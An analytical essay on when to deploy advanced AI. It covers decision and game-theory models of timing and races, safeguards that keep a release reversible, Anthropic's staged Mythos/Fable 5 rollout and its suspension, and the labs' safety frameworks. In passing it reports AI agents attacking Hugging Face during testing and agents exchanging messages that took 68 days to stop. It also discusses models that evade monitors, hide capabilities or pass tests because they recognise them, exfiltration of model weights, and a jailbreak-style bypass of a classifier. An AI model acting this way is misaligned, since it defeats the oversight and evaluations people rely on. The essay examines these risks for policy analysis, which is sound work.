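If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 81 to 83 percent, a proportional gain of about 2.3 percent. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, so on this view waiting is no longer worthwhile.

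A risk of 50 percent would take 9.4 years to fall to 19 percent. If research could halve the risk every year, people should wait 3.9 years, until it fell to 3.4 percent. If research removed only 1 percent of the risk a year, they should launch immediately at 50 percent, because too many people would die before waiting did much good. In this model, poor progress in safety research is therefore a reason to launch sooner, which many people would find hard to accept.

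### The same formula with humanity at stake

Bostrom mentions an earlier, simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as a year of background risk lowers it. If the background risk is *h* a year and the risk from AI falls at a constant proportional rate *r*, that time comes when the AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

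This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's, with the chance of extinction in place of the ordinary death rate. Suppose again that research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance a year of being destroyed by something other than AI. People should then wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent, whereas in Bostrom's model they should launch at 19 percent.

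The two models' limits therefore differ by a factor of about 20, even though their assumptions about AI are the same. In one, deaths before the launch count against waiting, while in the other the only aim is for humanity to survive and reach a good future. Most people probably care about both, which would put their limit in between. The limit also depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. If that background danger were 1 percent a year, the simpler model's limit would rise to about 9 percent.

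### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom's fuller model divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it to help them. Progress then slows as they run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A risk that starts at 20 percent falls to 14 percent in under four months and to about 10.5 percent a year later. Over the following five years, it falls only to about 8 percent.

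| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | None | 1 percent |
| 5 percent | 3.6 months | 3.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.3 years | 10.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 26 percent |
| 80 percent | 6.3 years | 32 percent |

These pauses also depend on the assumptions that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, are slightly averse to risk, and expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good as life today.

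If the most productive research has to wait for the real system, that is a reason to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, AGI is five years away and research until then reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. If the risk is 20 percent today and people could speed up development as much as they liked, they should build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

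The windfall is plausible, since OpenAI learned a lot about its long-running model by letting a few staff use it and then pausing. But Bostrom chose the size and speed of the windfall to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. He also assumes that a superintelligence becomes dangerous only at launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If much of the danger comes from running the system at all, a pause before deployment comes too late to prevent it. Hurrying through Phase 1 would then skip research that might have made Phase 2 safer.

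Bostrom considers the possibility that the world might become more dangerous during Phase 2, for instance because AI systems just short of AGI help people make biological weapons. In his model, this is a reason to launch sooner. If the death rate doubles, the best pause for a system with a 20 percent risk falls from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. Launching sooner makes sense if a successful launch would end the danger, but not if the danger comes from the system about to be launched.

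### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes some of the sharpest criticisms of Bostrom's analysis. Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He accepts that Bostrom is open about this, but he calls the explanation "a kind of deniability clause" and thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He worries that policymakers will use the results as a guide.

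In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered similar complaints by saying that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that nobody should quote the 97 percent as a risk he considers acceptable.

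Haggstrom's second objection is that the models measure people's wellbeing and mostly leave out their preferences. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, and argues that grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by younger people who want to save their parents. But this covers only people who are already alive, and nothing in the models balances the preference of someone who wants humanity to continue.

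The third objection is about consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a momentous step, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss this. Another critic similarly objected that in the surgery comparison, a planner seems to decide on the operation for the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This defends the calculation but doesn't settle who would ask the patient, and different patients would give different answers. Bostrom notes that old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people.

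One commenter argued that earlier generations were also going to die, so by the same reasoning they should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have ended long ago. If ten generations had each accepted a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had about an 11 percent chance of surviving all ten. A defender could answer that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of ending ageing. That is true, but the argument then depends on how likely superintelligence is to end ageing, which Bostrom assumes.

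Jones also raises a difficulty with his own model. For an individual, a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population both mean a 10 percent chance of dying, so they are equally bad in both models. Jones notes that many people feel they are not equal and would want lower limits. On the person-affecting view, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people would be about as acceptable as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept the first, and the second could leave no survivors to rebuild.

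Finally, people might find another way to live longer. Bostrom calculates how long the best pause would be if death rates fell, without superintelligence, to the level he expects after a successful launch. In the scenario where AGI is available now with a 50 percent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if people also discount the future by only 1.5 percent a year. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall in death rates is. If specialised AI could deliver much of the medical progress, it could make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence.

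### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that trying to bring about a pause could do harm, even if a pause would be best in theory. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause later when it would help more. Badly designed rules could occupy safety staff with paperwork. Development could move to less careful places, or into military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Computer chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, leaving society no practice with the steps in between.

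A temporary pause could become permanent, which is the worry that matters most for the value of waiting. Bostrom suggests that people might postpone the launch each time its date arrived, especially if those in charge were always healthy enough to wait. An international ban would be the most likely to last too long, because nobody could continue development elsewhere. A pause by one leading company would end on its own when rivals caught up, though current leads are only a few months.

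A pause that nobody can end destroys the option to deploy later, so people should judge it as they would an irreversible release. This is a good argument for deciding in advance what would end a pause, but a weaker one against pausing at all. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his list, and he accepts that even a failed call for a pause might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

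### Letting the evidence set the date

The models so far assume that people know how high the risk is, but Bostrom's last model does not. When AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time they remove another fifth of the remaining risk. A system whose risk is 30 percent at that moment has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

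By the first test, research has brought the average risk down from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. One pass is not enough to tell a fairly safe system from a dangerous one that passed by luck, but a long run of passes or failures is much more informative. After each result, people can launch the system or keep working on it.

Testing doesn't always mean waiting longer. The scenarios below differ in how soon AGI arrives and how fast safety research progresses, and times are measured from when AGI becomes available.

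| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI available now | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4 percent | 16.9 percent |
| AGI in five years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1 percent | 11.5 percent |

In the first scenario, tests let people launch about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. In the second, they wait twice as long and take less risk. People are better off with tests in both cases because they can launch early when the system seems safe and hold back when it doesn't, which they can't do with a fixed date. Bostrom concludes that people should look for "an optimal policy that conditions on evidence" instead of a single best launch date.

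The other models also give a condition for acting rather than a date. In Binder's model, people launch once the risk has fallen far enough compared with the background danger. In Jones's first model, they stop when life has become too valuable to gamble with. The rule for each release also depends on conditions, since a new estimate of the risk can reverse the decision. A promise to release in March, or to pause for exactly six months, is right only if everything turns out as people expected when they made it.

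However, Bostrom assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, which may not be true of systems that recognise when they are being tested. If such a system passed every test and people lowered their estimate of the risk each time, they would launch sooner than if they had run no tests.

Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A developer who has announced a launch date and sold the product in advance will find a failed test much harder to accept. It therefore helps to write down beforehand which results would stop a release, who has the authority to stop it, and what evidence would let it go ahead.

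## What competition does to the value of waiting

A developer that waits can lose its opportunity to a competitor. Pindyck's widget firm expected $300 from building its factory at once and $386 from waiting a year to see the price. If a competitor has more than about a 22 percent chance of taking the whole market during that year, the firm should build now, even though it would still learn just as much by waiting.

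That chance depends on what the competitor expects the firm to do. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published in 2002) models two firms that can each pay to start research towards the same patent. In the extreme case, the first firm to invest gets everything, so each wants to invest just before the other. They keep moving their investment dates earlier until investing is barely profitable, and the value of waiting disappears.

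Competition usually removes only part of the value of waiting. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a second firm can still enter the market later. Entering costs 100, and demand rises and falls unpredictably. By the paper's formula, a firm with no rival would wait until an index of demand reached about 8.2. With two firms, one enters at 6.26 and the other waits until 12.32. If demand is already at 8 when the opportunity appears, there is a 28 percent chance that both enter at once. Each then gets 14, half of what it would have got by letting the other enter first.

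### When rivals wait for each other

Competition can also make firms wait longer. In Weeds's full model, starting research doesn't guarantee success, so a firm that starts second can still win the patent. But once one firm starts, the other has less reason to wait and soon follows. Each may therefore hold back to avoid setting off a race, and both can end up investing later than a firm with no rival would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. This delay is more likely when the value of the patent is very uncertain, or when research succeeds so slowly that a head start is worth little.

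Huisman and Kort found in *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003) that competition can lead to anything from a rush to invest first to an advantage for the firm that invests second. For example, if a much better technology is likely to arrive soon, the first firm may be stuck with the old one.

The second firm can also learn from the first one's mistake. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, assume that one firm's investment immediately shows both firms whether the project is good. For example, investing might cost 10, and a good project might bring the first firm 30 and the second 20, while a bad one brings nothing. If the project has a 40 percent chance of being good, going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 4, because the second firm invests only if the project is good. At 70 percent, going first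 is worth 11 and going second is worth 7.

AI developers can learn from each other's failures too, but only from failures that leave them able to use the lesson.

### A catastrophe that both players suffer

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to AGI between two players, such as the United States and China. The race ends when one of them deploys. That player wins the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

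Suppose the prize is worth 20, deploying costs 8, and deployment has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000. A player that deploys can expect 0.9 × 20 − 8 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −90. If it lets its rival deploy instead, it spends and wins nothing but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −100, which is 10 worse. If each player would lose a million in the catastrophe, the two figures become −99,990 and −100,000, and deploying is still better by 10.

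In general, let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the system is safe, *D* each player's loss in a catastrophe, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the player that comes second. The two choices are worth:

- deploy first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- let the rival deploy: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both contain the expected loss (1 − *π*)*D*, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Deploying first is better whenever the prize is greater than

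*I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

which is about 8.9 in the example, where the winner takes everything (*S* = 0). This is the pre-emption threshold.

Tan's other threshold, the survival threshold, is the prize at which a player would do better by deploying than if nobody deployed. It is

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*),

or 120 in the example. If the prize is between 8.9 and 120, a player will deploy to avoid being beaten, although it expects to end up worse off than if both had held back. Tan calls this band the "suicide region".

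| Loss to each player | Prize above which a player deploys to avoid being beaten | Prize above which deploying is better for that player than no deployment | Prize above which deploying is better for the two players together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.9 | 20 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 120 | 231 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 1,120 | 2,231 |

When the catastrophe is worse, the prize must be larger to justify deployment, but the players are not discouraged from deploying, so the band gets wider. The figures in the last column are higher because a catastrophe harms both players, while the player that deploys considers only its own loss.

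Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. The damage from a nuclear war therefore counts against striking and not against waiting.

Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. This fits the model, but we would also see it if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

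### Does waiting really leave the risk unchanged?

The loss cancels only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the player waits. Let *p* be its probability if the player deploys and *q* its probability if the player waits. If *G* is what the player expects to gain from winning after paying the cost of deployment, then deploying is better by

*G* − (*p* − *q*)*D*.

In the example, *G* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. When *p* and *q* are both 10 percent, deploying gains 10. If *q* is 8 percent instead, deploying loses 10. Deploying breaks even when *q* is 9 percent, or 9.9 percent if *D* is 10,000. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal once waiting reduces the risk even slightly.

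Waiting could reduce the risk because the rival might not deploy either. If there is a one in five chance of that, *q* falls to 8 percent. The rival might also deploy later, after more safety research. Tan assumes that research time makes a system safer, but he uses the same *π* for both choices, as if the rival would deploy at the same moment. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year and the rival would take another year, *q* is 9 percent and the player gains nothing by going first.

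A successful first deployment might not stop the rival from deploying too. The player that goes first would then face two 10 percent risks, or 19 percent in total, compared with 10 percent if it stayed out. Deploying would lose 80. Tan rules this out by assuming that the winner dominates everyone else, a strong assumption when the leaders of the race are only months apart.

But *q* can be higher than *p* if the rival is more careless. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy in this case the "saviour premium". If the rival's system has a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, deploying first gains 30 instead of 10. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Both players can believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

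A policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk." That is true when *p* equals *q*, but neither the model nor the history of the race establishes that they are equal.

### Liability, shared prizes and warning shots

A penalty that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 1,000 for causing a catastrophe raises the pre-emption threshold from 8.9 to 120 and closes the band. A liability of 2,000, twice each player's loss, raises the threshold to 231, so a player deploys only when deploying benefits the two players combined.

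Because nobody could collect the penalty after a catastrophe that killed everyone, Tan proposes that players deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. The deposit could be much smaller than the penalty in his formula, which players pay only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Losing 200 for certain is as strong a deterrent, on average, as a 10 percent chance of losing 2,000. But somebody would need enough authority over both players to hold their deposits, and the certificate would have to be reliable.

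Tan accepts that no company or country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, and that even a smaller penalty would narrow the band. A player that expected to dominate the world might still think dominance was worth the money.

Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to go first. If the second player receives about 48 percent of the prize in the example, the band closes, because the winner's slightly larger share no longer makes up for the cost and risk of deploying. With an equal split, nobody gains by being first. Tan suggests a treaty based on a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to share very large gains from AI. But a winner powerful enough to take everything could also break the promise. Huisman and colleagues note a similar problem with ordinary firms, since a firm that has already invested can't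 be relied on to compensate the one that let it go first.

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not have much effect by itself, though many people hope such a warning shot would persuade everyone to slow down. The disaster would raise the players' estimates of *D*, which cancels out, and it would speed up the race if each player thought its own system was safer than the others'. He thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

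But a warning can also change the other numbers. It might convince the players that their systems are less likely to work safely, which lowers *π* and with it the chance of winning anything. With a prize of 20, a player in the example would stop wanting to go first if it estimated that chance at below 40 percent. A warning might also make the rival more cautious, which lowers *q*. OpenAI postponed its next major model after the attack on Hugging Face, without waiting for a new liability law. This shows that a warning can slow a company that has competitors, but it doesn't refute Tan, because postponing one model is a much smaller decision than giving up a race for world dominance.

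### Restraint before a race begins

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough shared risk can make restraint stable. In their model, two countries each choose at the start whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to rush. If either rushes, both lose an amount *c*, which represents the danger.

Let coming first be worth 100 and coming second 20. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances, while a country that rushes alone has an 80 percent chance of coming first. Rushing alone therefore brings an extra 0.3 × 80 = 24. If *c* is 10, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 40, a country that expects the other to hold back should hold back too. In general, restraint is stable when

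(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*,

where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that rushes.

Even with *c* at 40, a country that expects the other to rush should also rush, because it will lose the 40 either way and rushing still brings it an extra 24. This is Tan's cancellation effect again. The two models differ mainly in what each player expects of the other. Tan says he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will keep accelerating. But in his example, too, a player confident that its rival would hold back should do the same, because deploying is worth −90 and mutual restraint is worth zero.

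Restraint is easier to maintain while AGI is far off. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn something from their AI each round until AGI arrives. With *c* at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI each round, restraint is stable if the normal pace earns a country at least 1.6 more per round than rushing alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 14 more. But rushing may well earn more before AGI arrives, since customers want the most capable systems. Countries that can respond to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to rush permanently if the other does.

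Other models give different results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that stopping work on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

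Such restraint depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Tan agrees that monitoring helps while the rival is far from ready, because the leader can then take its time. Near the end of the race, monitoring could backfire, because a country that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

### Silence before a large release

A company's publications are one source of information about its progress, but they may stop when outsiders most need them. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can make cheap, reversible patches to its AI or a costly change that is harder to reverse, such as moving to a new base model. The firm also chooses how often to publish results about performance and safety. Each publication can shift buyers' opinion of the firm, so in the model the firm briefly stops publishing when it is close to a major decision.

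The model predicts long quiet periods, bursts of patches and occasional large releases. It also predicts that just before a large release, the firm will publish less often and its results will vary less, and that both frequency and variation will jump when the release comes. Published performance should settle at one level after patches and another after large releases. If lenders affect timing, they should affect the timing of large releases rather than patches, because a new owner could easily undo a patch.

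Buhai proposes testing these predictions with release notes, evaluation reports and safety advisories. A quiet period before a launch would not alone confirm the model, since staff might be too busy to publish. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't show that competition causes the silence. If the predictions are right, though, regulators and rivals will see the least new evidence just before the releases that are hardest to undo.

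## Ways to keep a release reversible

A developer can often make a release more reversible by giving up some of its value. In the two-period example, when *η*, the probability that nobody can undo the release, is 0.5, deploying now is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.72, so the developer waits. A safeguard that lowers *η* to 0.2 raises the value of deploying now to 0.81, so it is worth adopting if it takes away no more than 0.09 of that value. An easier safeguard that lowers *η* only to 0.4 would be worth nothing, because deploying now would be worth 0.70, which is still less than waiting.

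Over infinitely many periods, the cutoff for *η* was about 0.04, which is hard to reach with any single measure. Developers can combine several measures that act on different quantities.

| Measure | What it changes | What it costs | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering a service instead of publishing weights | Lowers *η* | Users depend on the developer and must share data with it | Someone steals or imitates the model |
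| Limiting access to trusted users | Lowers *x*, and *d* if the users are careful | Most people go without the benefit | Trusted users reveal little about misuse by strangers |
| Limiting use to a few staff | Lowers *x* | Learning is slower | The model can reach the developer's own systems |
| Monitoring with the power to pause | Speeds up learning | Privacy, staff time and false alarms | Staff explain an alarm away, or the model avoids the monitor |
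| Keeping an earlier version to return to | Lowers *η* | Running two versions, and lost work after a switch | The harm has already happened, or users can't do without the new version |
| Releasing what the system makes, but not the system | Lowers *x* for the system | People lose its general usefulness | The product is itself dangerous |
| Keeping older ways of working alive | Lowers *η* | Paying for skills that people rarely need | The skills fade, or competitors save the money |

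Published weights can't be recalled. Offering a model only as a service lowers *η*, but not to zero. A rival can train its own model on the service's answers, a practice known as distillation, and the first developer can't withdraw the imitation. Anthropic screens requests to its strongest models partly to prevent this.

OpenAI has mentioned releasing only a model's products when the model's risks outweigh its benefits. This works well for software repairs, because a programmer can check a repair without trusting the AI that wrote it. The approach is weaker when nobody knows what to check, as with Wentworth's fusion generator. It also doesn't reduce the danger of running the model.

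Preserving old skills can cost little. If the ten-office agency had kept three clerks working on real claims and ready to train others, all ten offices could have adopted AI and still been able to switch back, one after another. But each manager would prefer that another office pay the clerks. Gans recommends changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI adoption more reversible, which in this case would mean paying the three salaries centrally.

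### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used several of these measures for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave access to Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first.

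This kept *x* small and also lowered *d*. Once a flaw is repaired everywhere, no later model from any developer can exploit it. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The partners soon learned that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

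The backlog then grew. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck used Anthropic's figures to count 26,153 findings, of which 202 were fixed and 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Both counts may miss repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. Even so, the trial reduced *d* much more slowly than one would expect from the number of discoveries. A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous if anyone steals it.

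In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws found by Anthropic's model Mythos had been repaired, and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since it can still publish them later but can't retract them once they are out. For many flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that will let it prove later what it knew. But a hash doesn't help outsiders judge now whether the flaws are serious, so Schneier's complaint about trust is fair.

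The trial with trusted partners also provided almost no evidence of how strangers would use the model, because partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation were never likely to use it for extortion. Anthropic planned to learn about strangers' behaviour separately, by trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on a Mythos model.

### The general release of Claude Fable 5

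On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that this was less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

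The safeguards probably didn't go from inadequate to adequate in seven days. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But neither post gave a test result the safeguards had to achieve, and outsiders could not tell what had changed.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with restricted access, are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI programs called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Trusted security partners got Mythos 5, without the limits on hacking. Anthropic could therefore choose a different *x* for each ability, so that almost everyone could use the model for office work and very few could use it to attack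 software.

Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks. This reduces customers' privacy, so a reviewer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, was careful about what to share with Fable 5.

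According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic covertly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research and reversed the policy a day later, on 10 June, after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Secrecy works poorly with iterative deployment because users can't report problems with a restriction they don't know about.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

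The release became a test of rollback on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers because it could not verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed real-time nationality checks, which would allow a narrower withdrawal.

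Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

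Access to the model was reversible, since Anthropic withdrew it within hours. The ServeTheHome reviewer lost a project that the older models handled much less accurately. That loss was mild after three days of use, but it could be severe after three years. If somebody had already obtained an attack program, Anthropic could not have recalled it, though it knew of no harm resulting from the bypass. A rollback also could not make people forget that such a model was possible.

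Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic is right that the bypass was weak evidence that the stronger model added danger, because much weaker models had the same fault. But the government may not have known that on 12 June, and a short suspension does little harm when a system can be restored. For the hypothetical system in the first section, 19 days offline would lose about 0.5 if the system were harmless and save about 2.6 if it were harmful. The suspension would be worthwhile if the probability of harm were above one in six.

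Somebody therefore has to judge quickly how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common score based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. In October, Anthropic expanded its separate programme for vetted security professionals to three levels of access and said the Glasswing partners would move into one of them.

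### What the developers' frameworks require

Being able to withdraw a model helps only if someone decides to do it in time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that sets out some of these decisions in advance. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of July 2026.

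| Developer | Condition | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" capability and could make existing routes to severe harm much easier | Put sufficient safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" capability and could open new routes to severe harm | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |
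| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Approve a written safety case before public launch, and also before large-scale internal use if the ability concerns AI research |
| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and is clearly ahead of all competitors | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
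| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |

Whether these conditions apply early enough depends on the danger. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a check before release is early enough. A model that might sabotage its developer from inside could do irreversible harm during internal use or even testing. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a check that applied only before release would not have stopped the attack.

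OpenAI's "Critical" level applies during development, but only once a model has the dangerous ability. For AI that improves itself, the two signs are a model that outperforms human research scientists, and new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI will have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the second sign is complete. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level, but they can do so only if the company tests often enough and the model doesn't hide what it can do.

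Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter than its present one. It committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

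Of Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay, one applies if it is clearly winning the race and the other if every rival is careful. Neither applies in a close race with a careless rival, where the models in the last section predict the most dangerous decisions. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must say publicly that it has done so.

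OpenAI and Anthropic both treat irreversibility as part of the danger. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track is that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems whose sabotage could irreversibly make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage nobody notices. This is too narrow, since a company might notice at once that a model had copied its weights to outside computers and still be unable to get them back.

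The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Outsiders may therefore learn of these risks weeks after the company starts using the model.

### Just below the threshold

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt when a model can fully automate AI research. If a model could automate nearly all of that research, the framework would still let the company release it with safeguards and learn from what went wrong. Critics object that a model almost able to improve itself is already too dangerous for iterative deployment.

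If AI research speeds up, lessons from deployment may come too late. OpenAI took 68 days to stop the agents that were exchanging messages. If research were five times as fast, that delay would allow as much progress as 340 days at the normal rate, and the model would be long out of date by the time developers learned from it. Failures may also become harder to see if developers train away the visible misbehaviour and leave its cause. Users may tolerate some misbehaviour if the model is useful enough.

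An obvious answer is to act earlier, and Anthropic accepts that earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements might be sensible. But it is hard to tell where the company stands relative to even its existing threshold. That threshold is met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling here means that if the resources and efficiency behind a model normally grow ninefold in a year, they would instead grow 81-fold.

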